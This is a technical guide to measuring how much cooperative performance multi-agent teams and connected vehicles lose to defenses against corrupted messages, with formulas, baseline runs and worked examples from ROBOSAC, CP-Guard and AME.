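# Measuring the cooperative performance lost to communication defenses in multi-agent teams

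## Why defending messages costs a team performance

A cooperative multi-agent team is a group of robots, vehicles or software agents that share a goal while each senses only part of the surroundings. Members send one another messages to fill the gaps, and they usually perform better this way than they would acting alone. But an attacker who controls a single member, or the channel it transmits on, can feed false information to the rest. Researchers have built defenses that ignore, outvote, discount or rewrite suspicious messages. No such defense separates true from false perfectly, so some true information is also lost, which can make the team perform worse even when nobody is attacking.

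Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual mathematical model of such a team, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ that no agent sees whole. Each agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$ based on its own history. The joint action changes the state and yields one reward $r_t$ for the whole team. The agents' policies, meaning their rules for choosing actions, aim to maximize the expected return

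$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Communication adds one more input: with $N$ agents, each policy also takes in the messages from the other $N-1$.

An *honest message* comes from an uncompromised teammate and arrives unaltered. It may still be wrong because of ordinary sensor error. A *corrupted message* is one that an attacker has written or altered.

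### Two running examples

One example is a search team, such as the nine agents in FoodCollector, a simulated task used in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). Each agent looks for food of its own color with short-range sensors and tells the others what it observes, and the agents lose reward at every time step with food left over. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-agent version in which an agent that finds another's food broadcasts the coordinates, so the other can go straight there. The same paper also uses Predator Prey, in which five agents on a ten-by-ten grid must all reach a fixed prey. Each sees only the cells next to it, so whichever agent finds the prey first has information that all the others need.

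The other example is a group of connected vehicles that pool what their sensors pick up. In the procedure described in *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle runs its sensor data through a neural network to produce a feature map, a grid of numbers summarizing what is at each location. It converts the map to the coordinates of the receiving vehicle (the "ego" vehicle), compresses it if necessary, and transmits it. The ego vehicle fuses the incoming maps with its own, for instance by taking the maximum at each location, and decodes the result into boxes around objects or a labeled map of the scene from above. Sharing feature maps is called intermediate fusion. Vehicles can instead share raw sensor data (early fusion) or lists of detected objects (late fusion). In all three cases, an honest message helps most where the ego vehicle's own view is blocked.

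### Scoring the team

For search tasks and games, papers report accumulated reward, win rate or the number of time steps to completion. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "win rate" for the share of tasks completed, whether that means beating the opponent in the combat game StarCraft II or reaching a destination without a collision. Fewer time steps are better, so an increase means the defense has reduced the team's performance. Reward has no common scale across tasks, so a ten-point drop is hard to interpret without comparing it to what the agents earn without communicating.

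Detection scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, divided by the total region the two cover. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) averages precision over the whole range of recall as the detector reports boxes with lower and lower confidence. For labeled maps, the measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which computes IoU separately for each class of object or surface and averages the results. This average can hide large differences between classes. In one of the defended runs in *CP-Guard* (2024), the mIoU was 39.34, but the IoU was 68.41 for road and 20.48 for pedestrians.

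In simulated traffic, *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measured an AP of 63.5 (at the 0.5 threshold) for an ego vehicle working alone and 81.3 when it used messages from five honest teammates. With one attacker among the five and no defense, AP fell to 39.7, far below the vehicle's score alone. A defense that loses honest messages risks losing the roughly 18 points that communication added.

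### What the attacker controls

An attacker can take over a teammate or alter messages in transit, and Hu and colleagues allow for both. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) model a compromised agent that changes only its messages and otherwise acts as before, since odd behavior would expose it. Their attacker tries to lower the whole team's reward. Sun and colleagues instead target one chosen victim, as does *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), where the adversary alters the messages a single agent receives and must balance damage against the risk of detection.

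Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Hu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, one with full access to the neural network, because every vehicle carries a copy of it. Xue and colleagues consider that too idealized and assume a black-box attacker, one without such access. An adaptive attack is stronger in a different way, because its designer knows the defense and optimizes the attack against the defended system.

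The most consequential difference between the attack models is how far a message may change. Under the small-perturbation model, the attacker sends $m' = m + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no number in the message changes by more than $\epsilon$. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, argue that such changes may be the most dangerous kind even when the attacker can send anything, because the receiver cannot tell them from honest messages. Sun and colleagues instead let the attacker replace up to $C$ of the $N-1$ incoming messages with anything, but leave the rest unchanged. They require $C < (N-1)/2$, which for nine agents means at most three of eight messages. They object to the small-perturbation model because replacing one word in a sentence, or shifting a signal by a few bits, produces a message that is numerically far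 from the original but still plausible. Yu and colleagues also set no limit on the size of the change, but their attacker alters each message with a fixed probability, so the number of corrupted messages varies from step to step.

A defense's *adversary budget* is the number $C$, or the share $\eta$, of corrupted senders it is set to withstand. The budget is fixed in advance, so a team configured for two attackers gives up information to guard against them whether or not they exist.

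### Six ways to treat a message, and what each one loses

Every defense faces the same difficulty, which is that a message is useful because it tells the receiver something new, but the receiver can check it only against what it already knows or what other teammates report. Yu and colleagues therefore argue against simply identifying false messages and deleting them, since an agent cannot reliably judge which messages to trust completely and which to ignore when they carry information it lacks. The performance lost should depend on how much teammates' observations overlap. Losing one report hardly matters if several teammates see the same food, but if only one sees it, its honest report is hard to distinguish from a lie.

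Voting over random subsets relies on that overlap. In Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), the agent learns to act on $k$ randomly chosen messages. When deployed, it runs the same policy on every subset of size $k$ and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous. Under stated conditions, the method has a certificate, which is a proved bound on what any attack within the budget can do. But the vote can also discard honest information that only one teammate has. With nine agents and $k = 2$, there are 28 subsets and each message appears in only seven, so that teammate's report may lose to the 21 votes cast without it. Yu and colleagues found that AME did badly in their tasks even without an attack, and blamed its reliance on consensus, which "prevents agents from getting exclusive information". Ma and colleagues found instead that AME slightly raised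 the attack-free win rate in all eight of their comparisons. The tasks may differ in how much only one agent knows, though neither group tested that explanation.

In Li and colleagues' ROBOSAC, the ego vehicle detects objects alone, then again with a random group of teammates, and accepts the joint result if the two sets of boxes match closely enough. Otherwise it draws another group, and after a fixed number of failures it falls back on its own view. It therefore discards the messages of every honest teammate outside the accepted group, or of all honest teammates if no group passes. The test can also reject useful messages, because teammates help most when they change the ego vehicle's picture of the scene, and the test treats a large change as a sign of an attack. Performance depends heavily on the threshold for agreement. In *CP-Guard*, which also checks collaborators for consistency with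 the ego vehicle, mIoU under attack was 25.97 with the threshold at 0.02, 39.34 at 0.08 and 37.52 at 0.15. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) describes a more recent method that puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and revises its estimate of the number of attackers from frame to frame, which may let it keep more honest messages when there are few attackers.

A softer approach is to weight messages by estimated reliability. Yu and colleagues' ADMAC turns each message into a set of preferences over the possible actions, multiplies these by a reliability score between 0 and 1, and adds them to the agent's own preferences. The score comes from a classifier that compares the message with the agent's observation and memory. ADMAC discards no messages, but it discounts honest ones that score low. Some of this discounting is deliberate, because the training procedure labels a message reliable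 if it favors the action the agent would most likely take without an attack, and labels an unaltered message that favors a different action "unreliable". Discounting such a message may do no harm, which is one reason a low weight on an honest message does not by itself prove a loss in performance.

Trust-based exclusion gathers evidence about each sender over time and drops those whose trust falls below a threshold. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a trust estimator for vehicles that keeps a separate record for each disputed object and uses the worst record to cap the sender's overall trust. This is meant to catch an attacker who lies about one object and tells the truth about the rest, but a mistaken verdict on one object can also make the team discard everything else an honest vehicle reports. Such errors are usually measured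 by the *false rejection rate*, the share of honest senders or messages that a defense flags or discards. In the paper's tests, before any attack began, the older trust estimator MATE flagged between 22 and 28 percent of honest vehicles, and SABER flagged at most 1.52 percent. Both figures depend on the thresholds chosen. They also measure how many vehicles were flagged, not how many objects the team missed, and flagging a vehicle that saw nothing new does little harm.

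Xue and colleagues repair messages instead of removing them. A detector picks out likely corrupted messages, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to restore the original content. The reconstructor may wrongly alter an honest message that the detector picks by mistake, so Xue and colleagues also trained it on honest messages to teach it to leave them unchanged. Some damage seems to remain. When Ma and colleagues added R-MACRL, the full version of this defense, to two communication methods in four tasks without any attack, win rates fell in six of the eight cases, by at most 2.5 percentage points. They attribute the drop in StarCraft, from 81.2 to 80.9 percent, to the defense changing correct messages. Yu and colleagues doubt the whole approach because a useful message contains information the receiver lacks and therefore cannot restore.

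The last approach leaves incoming messages alone and retrains the team under attack. In ordinary adversarial training, the agents practice against corrupted messages. Ma and colleagues' DMAC instead trains an adversary to block the most important channels, which pushes the team to spread its communication more evenly. Retraining can reduce performance because an agent that has practiced with corrupted messages may learn to rely on its own sensors and ignore accurate messages. Yu and colleagues saw slightly worse attack-free results after adversarial training. Tu and colleagues saw slightly better ones in object detection, and DMAC raised the attack-free win rate in all eight of Ma and colleagues' comparisons. Because a defense can reduce performance but doesn't always, its effect has to be measured.

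### What an evaluator has to find out

The team's score is the only measure affected by every way a defense can waste honest information. Counting rejected messages is not enough in general, because subset voting and retraining can waste honest information without flagging any sender.

The *clean cost* of a defense is the team's attack-free score with all messages in use minus its attack-free score with the defense switched on. Judging the size of this loss also requires the score of agents working alone, because three points of AP are a small part of an 18-point gain from communication but most of a four-point gain.

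Comparing a defended team under attack with an undefended one overstates how well the defense works. In Li and colleagues' traffic scenes, a defense could raise AP from 39.7 to 55 and still fall short of the 63.5 that a vehicle would score by ignoring every message.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attacker. Tu and colleagues report that it stopped small perturbations almost perfectly when they knew the threat in advance. Sun and colleagues trained agents against two learned attackers that could replace whole messages, but those agents were no more robust than agents with no defense.

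## Choosing the baselines and computing the loss

Three runs without an attacker are enough to measure how much performance a team loses to a defense: one in which agents act alone, one in which they use every message with no defense, and one with the defense switched on. Explaining that loss and comparing it with the protection the team gains takes three more runs with an attacker present.

### The six runs

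| Run | Messages in use | Attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | None | Makes no difference | $S_0$ |
| Undefended clean | All | Absent | $S_U$ |
| Defended clean | Whatever the defense keeps | Absent | $S_D$ |
| Undefended under attack | All, including corrupted ones | Present | $A_U$ |
| Defended under attack | Whatever the defense keeps | Present | $A_D$ |
| Ideal defense under attack | Every honest message, no corrupted ones | Present | $A_I$ |

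The difference $S_U - S_0$ measures how much communication improves the team's performance, and $S_U - S_D$ measures how much performance the defense loses when nobody attacks. Neither depends on the choice of attack. The protection the defense provides, $A_D - A_U$, does depend on it, because a more damaging attack lowers $A_U$ and can make the same defense look better. In tests by Sun and colleagues, undefended agents facing strong adaptive attackers sometimes performed worse than an agent that received no messages, so $A_D$ must also be compared with $S_0$. The difference $S_D - A_D$ measures the damage the attack still does to a defended team. Whether the protection outweighs the performance lost without an attack depends on how often attacks happen, and the calculation is in a later section.

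The ideal run splits the total shortfall under attack into two parts:

$$S_U - A_D = (S_U - A_I) + (A_I - A_D).$$

The first part of the loss comes from information the team no longer gets because a teammate has stopped reporting truthfully. A defense that only chooses which messages to use cannot recover this information, but one that repairs messages might recover some of what the compromised teammate saw. The second part comes from the defense's own mistakes, when it accepts corrupted messages or loses honest ones.

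The ideal run is usually easy to add, because the evaluator knows which senders are corrupted and can drop their messages. A detector that averages feature maps, like the one Li and colleagues used, accepts any number of them, but a policy network with a fixed slot for each teammate may behave strangely when a slot is empty, if that never happened in training. The result would then reflect the network's response to unfamiliar input as well as the missing information. Training the network with some messages missing avoids this, as long as the undefended runs use the same network.

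### The formulas

For a measure where higher is better, such as reward, win rate or AP:

$$\text{clean cost} = S_U - S_D, \qquad \text{communication gain} = S_U - S_0,$$

$$\text{share of gain lost} = \frac{S_U - S_D}{S_U - S_0}.$$

For a measure where lower is better, such as time to completion, the clean cost becomes $S_D - S_U$ and the communication gain becomes $S_0 - S_U$. The share of the gain lost to the defense is unchanged because both signs flip. Suppose a search team needs 20 steps with all messages, 23 with a defense and 35 without communication. The clean cost is 3 steps and the gain is 15 steps, so the defense removes 20 percent of the gain.

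A share of 0 means the defense doesn't lower the team's attack-free score, and a share of 1 means the defended team does no better than it would without communication. Above 1, it does worse than agents working alone. A negative share means the defense improved the attack-free score, as some retraining methods do. Rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the share, which makes the share easier to compare across tasks than a raw number of points.

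The share becomes unstable when the gain is small. An error of half a point in the defended score moves the share by about 3 percentage points if the gain is 17.8, but by about 15 if the gain is 3.36. Both gains come from the experiments below. If the gain is close to zero or negative, the share is meaningless. It therefore makes sense to report the raw scores as well.

Many papers report only enough data for a similar calculation with $A_D$ in place of $S_D$. This gives the share of the gain lost *under attack*, which combines the loss caused by the defense with any harm the attacker still does.

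### A worked example: ROBOSAC

Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on 100 frames of one simulated intersection, with an ego vehicle and five teammates. In the defended runs, one of the five was an attacker, and the ego vehicle drew groups of three. They varied the sampling budget, the number of groups the vehicle may try in each frame before falling back on its own view. The next section covers the formula linking this budget to the assumed share of attackers. The last two columns below are calculated from their AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

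| Run | AP | Frames in which the vehicle found three honest teammates | Points below the top | Share of the 17.8-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest teammates, no defense | 81.3 | – | 0 | 0% |
| Three honest teammates, no defense | 78.0 | – | 3.3 | 19% |
| Defended, up to 7 groups | 77.3 | 100% | 4.0 | 22% |
| Defended, up to 5 groups | 76.6 | 96% | 4.7 | 26% |
| Defended, up to 3 groups | 74.8 | 77% | 6.5 | 37% |
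| Defended, 1 group | 69.8 | 45% | 11.5 | 65% |
| Ego vehicle alone | 63.5 | – | 17.8 | 100% |
| Undefended under attack | 39.7 | – | 41.6 | 234% |

With seven tries, the defended vehicle scored 77.3, which is 4.0 points below the top score and a loss of 22 percent of what communication added. Three honest teammates score only 78.0 even with no attacker, so 3.3 of the 4.0 points come from using three teammates instead of five, rather than from mistakes in spotting the attacker.

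The other 0.7 points may be mostly noise. Li and colleagues report four scores, ranging from 77.3 to 77.9, for what appear to be the same settings.

At smaller sampling budgets, the vehicle instead lost points because it ran out of tries and ignored all its teammates, including four honest ones. With a single try, it found three honest teammates in 45 percent of frames. If it scored 78.0 in those frames and 63.5 in the rest, its average would be 70.0, close to the reported 69.8. The same calculation for three tries gives 74.7, against a reported 74.8. AP does not strictly average across frames, but the match suggests that few corrupted messages got through.

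All four defended scores come from runs with an attacker, so none is a defended clean score, and the 22 percent is not the share of gain lost as defined above. A rough estimate of the defended clean score is at most about 78.0, because with the same settings and no attacker, the vehicle would still look for groups of three. On that estimate, the defense loses at least 3.3 points when there is no attacker, and more if some honest groups fail the agreement test.

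Li and colleagues also don't report the ideal run. With one attacker among five teammates, a perfect defense would use all four honest ones, but the paper gives scores only for three and five teammates. If AP rises with each added teammate, the score for four lies between 78.0 and 81.3, so the defense fell 0.7 to 4.0 points short of the ideal. That range is too wide to tell whether a better way of selecting teammates would help much. The 78.0 is a fair upper bound for a vehicle that only uses groups of three, but a defense that kept a fourth honest teammate could exceed it.

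A second set of results from the same scene shows why a score measured under attack cannot replace one measured without an attack. The top score was 81.8, and the vehicle alone scored 64.1. The defended vehicle scored 77.9 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the message step by step in whichever direction most increases the detector's error. It scored 74.5 under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which solves a different optimization problem. The shortfall from the top score is 22 percent of the gain over the vehicle alone under PGD and 41 percent under C&W. The performance lost to the defense when there is no attack would be the same in both cases.

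### When a small loss is most of the gain

*CP-Guard* reports an upper bound of 40.45 mIoU, apparently with all collaborators honest and no defense, and a lower bound of 37.09 for the ego vehicle alone. Communication therefore adds only 3.36 points. The third attack in the table below, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the message in a single step.

| Attack | Undefended mIoU | Defended mIoU | Points below the upper bound | Share of the 3.36-point gain |
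|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.57 | 39.30 | 1.15 | 34% |
| PGD | 14.34 | 39.34 | 1.11 | 33% |
| C&W | 29.80 | 37.95 | 2.50 | 74% |

Under the C&W attack, the defense raised mIoU by 8.15 points over the undefended system and finished 2.50 points below the upper bound. The defended vehicle scored only 0.86 points above the lower bound, which is what it would have scored by ignoring its teammates, so it lost about three quarters of the gain from cooperation. That share is more than three times as large as ROBOSAC's, although ROBOSAC lost more in raw points (4.0). The paper accurately describes the defended scores as close to the upper bound, but they are also close to the lower bound.

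The C&W attack did the least damage to the undefended system and the most to the defended one. An evaluator who chose the attack most damaging to the undefended system would have tested only with PGD and reported a loss of 33 percent.

These are again scores under attack, and *CP-Guard* has neither a defended clean run nor an ideal run. It attributes the weaker C&W result to the attack being harder to detect, which suggests that some corrupted messages got in. The FGSM and PGD scores are almost identical, even though the two attacks did very different damage without a defense. This could plausibly mean that the defense caught nearly all of those attackers and that the remaining 1.1 points reflect missing teammates, but only an ideal run could confirm it.

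Varying the defense's threshold shows the loss of honest information more directly. Raising it from 0.08 to 0.15 under the PGD attack lowered mIoU by only 1.8 points, but increased the loss from 33 percent of the communication gain to 87 percent. The researchers attribute this to the ego vehicle mistrusting honest collaborators.

The gain is so small partly because mIoU averages over classes that communication hardly helps. For other vehicles, messages raised IoU from 47.06 to 55.58, a gain of 8.52. For pedestrians the gain was 0.46, and the defended scores under all three attacks were below the ego vehicle's score alone. For buildings, the ego vehicle scored higher alone (30.51) than with everyone's messages (29.34), so there is no gain to lose. When the vehicle class is scored separately, the share of the gain lost under C&W is 75 percent, almost the same as for mIoU, but the larger gain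 makes that figure much less sensitive to noise. Evaluations meant to detect the loss from a defense should therefore look first at the objects that communication helps to find.

### Tasks that hide the cost

If a team barely needs messages, every defense will show almost no loss in clean performance, even one that blocks all communication.

This is a real danger with popular benchmarks. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) gave several learning methods an additional network that compresses all agents' histories into a shared signal. They tested it on two hard maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the standard set of StarCraft II combat tasks, and on one simulated football task. The signal made little difference, and sometimes the teams did worse with it. We would learn very little about a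 defense from a small loss in clean performance on these tasks.

Averaging over many tasks can also hide the loss. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out that pools of generated tasks mix those that require cooperation with those that merely permit it. One generator of kitchen tasks, for example, checks that each agent can cook and deliver a dish on its own, which guarantees that the task is solvable but also that no agent has to cooperate. If a defense lowers the score by 10 points on tasks that require messages and has no effect on the rest, and the two kinds are equally common, the average loss will be 5 points. Reporting results for each task avoids this problem.

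The loss can be large on one task and negligible on another. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) added subset voting in the style of AME to MAIC, a method in which agents send each other suggestions about which actions to take. The policy learned to act with one or two of the incoming messages missing, and at test time it voted over ten random subsets of the messages. In Hallway, agents walk along separate corridors, cannot see each other, and must reach the goal at the same moment. On one version of this task, with no attacker, MAIC completed 100 percent of episodes without voting and 5.3 percent with it. On a StarCraft map where five zealots fight one ultralisk, adding voting lowered the win rate only from 78.8 to 77.8 percent, which is within the spread of the results.

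Song and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that every message is essential in Hallway. A single missing position there can ruin the timing. The StarCraft map also belongs to a set designed to require communication, but its agents can presumably work out where to gather from only some of their teammates' messages. So a task that requires communication apparently won't reveal the performance lost to subset voting if the messages overlap.

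A different defense can reverse which of the two tasks shows the larger performance loss. In another experiment, Song and colleagues kept the MAIC model and changed only how its messages were encoded, to make them resist random noise. With the largest encoding and no noise, the team still completed every Hallway episode, but its win rate on the zealot map fell from 78.8 to 70.6 percent. They attribute the drop to the limited accuracy of the conversion, since that map has many more action values to transmit. Because a task that shows the loss from one defense may not show the loss from another, a good evaluation includes at least one task where messages overlap and one where they do not.

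### Testing whether a task needs messages

The most reliable test is to train one team with communication and another without it. Sun and colleagues did this with the same learning algorithm for both tasks in their main experiments, and plotted the rewards for FoodCollector beside the average reward of an agent that moves at random. If a team without messages hardly does better than the random agent, nearly everything the communicating team achieves depends on communication.

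A quicker test is to disrupt a trained team's messages. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this and cited the significant drop in performance as confirmation that the messages were useful. In a separate cooperative task, agents trained without communication failed to learn to cooperate. Disrupting messages measures how much a particular policy has come to rely on them. It will usually show a larger performance loss than training without messages, because an agent that expects messages has had no reason to learn a backup plan. Only training without messages gives a proper $S_0$, because it measures how well agents can do once they have learned to manage without them.

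The quality of the solo policy matters too. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) includes a navigation task in which agents learn their targets only from messages. Without messages they wander at random and reach 3.6 percent of their waypoints. This is a fair baseline, since an agent that does not know its destination could do little better. In the benchmark's search task, a coordinator assigns zones to the agents. Without messages they search at random and find 20.7 percent of the targets, but an agent that swept the area systematically by itself would probably find more. If so, the random baseline overstates the gain from communication, and any loss calculated as a share of that gain is too low.

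Another test varies the number of honest messages. In the ROBOSAC scene, the first three teammates raised AP by 14.5 points and the other two added 3.3, so a defense can reject messages from a couple of vehicles with little loss, but not from all of them. In Hallway, losing one or two messages made the team fail. Before anyone measures how many messages a defense rejects, a few runs like this, with no defense and no attacker, give a good idea of how much those rejections will reduce performance.

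### Tasks built to depend on communication

Researchers who study communication have put together tasks for which agents need it. One set is SMAC-Comm, a group of StarCraft maps that share their rules and rewards with ordinary SMAC. Jo and colleagues used four of them:

- one overseer and two roaches against four reapers
- one overseer and ten banelings against one roach
- five zealots against one ultralisk
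- three banelings against a hydralisk and a medivac

An overseer is an unarmed flying scout, so it helps mainly by telling the others what it sees. On the zealot map, agents that attack at once suffer heavy losses and do better if they first join up with a distant ally. Jo and colleagues compared several levels of communication on these maps: the learning method QMIX without messages, QMIX with a learned shared signal, and a version in which agents share their full observations. This comparison is a good template for evaluating a defense because it gives a no-communication score and an undefended clean score from closely related methods. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a larger map with 20 banelings and also uses foraging tasks in which agents can see only one cell away.

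Other designs restrict what agents see differently. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) uses StarCraft maps with limited vision, maze-like terrain or unpredictable starting positions, along with a version of Hallway in which separate groups must reach their goals at different times. The simplest case is Speaker-Listener, which *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes as a clean test of information asymmetry. One agent knows the target but cannot move, while the others can move but do not know it.

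Speaker-Listener clearly shows the need for messages, but it is a poor test for defenses that rely on agreement. With only one speaker, no other agent can confirm or outvote its messages, so a voting defense must either trust or ignore them. The SMAC-Comm maps with several similar units are more informative for these defenses, ideally alongside Hallway as a hard case.

### Keeping everything else the same

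The formulas assume that the runs differ only in communication and defense. If the defended team also has a larger network or a longer training run, the clean cost will include the effects of those differences.

On the zealot map with no attack, Song and colleagues found that a robust communication method called CroMAC won 64.5 percent of games and undefended MAIC won 78.8 percent. The performance lost to CroMAC's defense should be measured against CroMAC without that defense. CroMAC is a different system from MAIC and might do worse even with its protection removed, so the 14.3-point difference can't be attributed to the defense alone. Network size also varies widely among the paper's communication methods, from about 47,000 to 827,000 parameters. Comparing MAIC with and without voting is much closer to what an evaluator needs.

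The no-communication run needs the same care. Adding messages usually means adding a network to process them, and sometimes another training objective, and either could change performance regardless of what the messages contain. Jo and colleagues gave competing methods the same message network as their own, so that the network could not explain their method's advantage. An evaluator can similarly keep the message network in the no-communication team and feed it blank messages throughout training.

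For perception, the single-vehicle score may depend on whether the detector was trained to use data from other vehicles. Li and colleagues appear to have run their shared detector on the ego vehicle's feature map alone. A detector trained specifically for one vehicle might do better. If it scored 66 instead of 63.5, the communication gain would shrink to 15.3 points, and the same 4.0-point loss would be 26 percent of it.

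Training length matters because methods learn at different speeds. On one StarCraft map, QMIX took 2.16 million steps to reach a 50 percent win rate, while the method that Jo and colleagues propose took 1.28 million. If training had stopped at 1.5 million steps, the comparison would have reflected speed as much as final ability. This problem especially affects defenses that involve retraining. Adversarial training includes attacked episodes, so with an equal number of steps the defended team gets less practice in normal conditions. The evaluator should give each team the same number of steps and the same amount of tuning, then check that the learning curves have leveled off. If the defended team is still improving, its score is worth reporting both at the common cutoff and after further training, because more training can make up for slow learning but not for lost information.

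Defenses that don't change the trained network, such as ROBOSAC, are easier to evaluate. The same weights can process the same frames with the defense on and off, so any difference in the score is due to the defense.

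## Setting the assumed number of attackers

The assumed number of attackers affects how many honest messages a team gives up. Two evaluations of the same defense can therefore show very different performance losses in the absence of an attack, just because they assume different numbers of attackers. For AME and ROBOSAC, an evaluator can calculate much of this effect before running any experiments.

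### From budget to subset size in AME

Sun and colleagues train an AME agent with no attacker present, giving it a new random subset of $k$ of the $N-1$ incoming messages at each step. The resulting *subset policy* never acts on more than $k$ messages at once. After training, the agent applies this policy to every subset of $k$ messages and takes a vote among the resulting actions, or the median of each component if actions are continuous.

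With continuous actions, the guarantee requires

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The left side counts the subsets that contain no corrupted message, so the condition means that fully honest subsets form a majority. The median then lies within the range of actions computed from honest subsets. If those actions are speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive at a speed in that range. An action within the range isn't always safe. If some honest subsets lead to a left turn around an obstacle and others to a right turn, the median could send the agent straight into it.

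With discrete actions, the winning action must receive $u_{\max}$ votes, where

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

The right side counts the subsets that contain at least one corrupted message. If the winner has more votes than that, at least one subset with no corrupted messages voted for it. The agent can check this at every step without knowing which messages are corrupted.

In a team of nine agents, each agent receives eight messages. With $C = 1$, the share of honest subsets is $(8-k)/8$, which exceeds one half only up to $k = 3$. With $C = 2$, 15 of 28 subsets are honest for $k = 2$, but only 20 of 56 for $k = 3$. With $C = 3$, only 10 of 28 pairs are honest, so the agent has to consider one message at a time. With $C = 4$, no value of $k$ makes more than half of the subsets honest.

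| Budget $C$ | Largest $k$ | Subsets | Fully honest subsets | Votes needed (discrete actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56 | 35 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

An undefended policy can combine all eight messages. With a budget of two, AME still uses all eight, but each of its 28 votes combines only two of them. If the right action depends on three teammates' positions at once, no vote is based on enough information, and counting the votes doesn't help. This may partly explain why subset voting failed so badly in Hallway.

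No permitted choice of $k$ preserves a report that only one teammate can make, because the inequality that protects the team from attackers also causes this loss. For $C = 1$, it requires most subsets to exclude any given message, so a single teammate, honest or not, can decide a discrete vote only if the other votes are split.

The discrete guarantee is fragile for a related reason. With two attackers and $k = 2$, there are 15 honest pairs and the winner needs 14 votes, so the honest pairs must be almost unanimous. If one honest teammate's report changes the best action, the five honest pairs that include this report vote for the new action, which leaves at most ten honest votes for the alternative. The agent may still act well, but the guarantee no longer covers that step unless corrupted messages add enough votes.

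### What the certificate promises

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold at every step, the voting agent's reward under attack is at least the lowest reward the subset policy could get without an attack, across all sequences of random subsets. If the undefended team earns 100 and the subset policy's worst attack-free run earns 60, the certificate guarantees at least 60. The certificate does not limit how much reward the defense loses when there is no attack, so even a policy that had learned very little from its messages could have a valid certificate.

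For continuous actions, the guarantee subtracts a further term. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the expected return of the subset policy from state $s$ without an attack. The return of the voting agent under any attack within the budget is at least

$$\hat V(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, $\epsilon_P$ measures how differently such actions can change the environment, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value. With a discount factor of 0.99, an $\epsilon_P$ of 0.01 lowers the bound by about $V_{\max}$, which makes it nearly useless. In a simulator with deterministic movement, two different accelerations always lead to different states, so $\epsilon_P$ is 2, its maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent's action still stays within the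 honest range, but a paper that cites this certificate as a guarantee on reward should report $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$.

### From attacker share to group size in ROBOSAC

Li and colleagues set ROBOSAC's budget as a share $\eta$ of the teammates. If each teammate is honest with probability $1-\eta$, a random group of $s$ teammates is fully honest with probability $(1-\eta)^s$. The vehicle may draw $N$ groups per frame, where $N$ is here the number of samplings and not the number of agents. All the draws fail with probability $[1-(1-\eta)^s]^N$, so the chance of finding at least one honest group is

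$$p = 1 - \left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]^N.$$

Solving for $s$ and rounding down gives the largest group the vehicle can use:

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\left[1-(1-p)^{1/N}\right]}{\ln(1-\eta)} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and five samplings, the results are as follows.

| Assumed attacker share | Value before rounding | Teammates used | Honest teammates ignored if all five are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
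| 10% | 4.82 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 2 | 3 |
| 30% | 1.42 | 1 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0 | 5 |

When the assumed share of attackers is 40 percent, the vehicle ignores all its teammates and loses the whole 17.8-point gain from communication, although a team of five with that share of attackers still has three honest members. Five samplings find a single honest teammate with probability 0.9898, just below the target of 0.99, so the formula rounds the number of usable teammates down to zero. A sixth sampling, or a target of 0.98, would allow one teammate.

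That strictness makes little sense because ROBOSAC rejects attackers by comparing each group's result with the vehicle's own view, whatever the value of $p$. A lower $p$ only means that the vehicle runs out of tries more often and has to rely on its own view. At an assumed attacker share of 40 percent, the formula makes the vehicle rely on its own view in every frame to avoid a 1 percent chance of having to do so.

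It would be better to choose $s$ by its likely score. In the experiment with one attacker among five teammates, the formula allows groups of two when there are five samplings. Li and colleagues instead used groups of three, found an honest group in 96 percent of frames and scored 76.6 AP. If we average the scores of successful and failed frames, groups of two would have matched this only if two honest teammates scored about 76.7 AP, close to the 78.0 AP for three.

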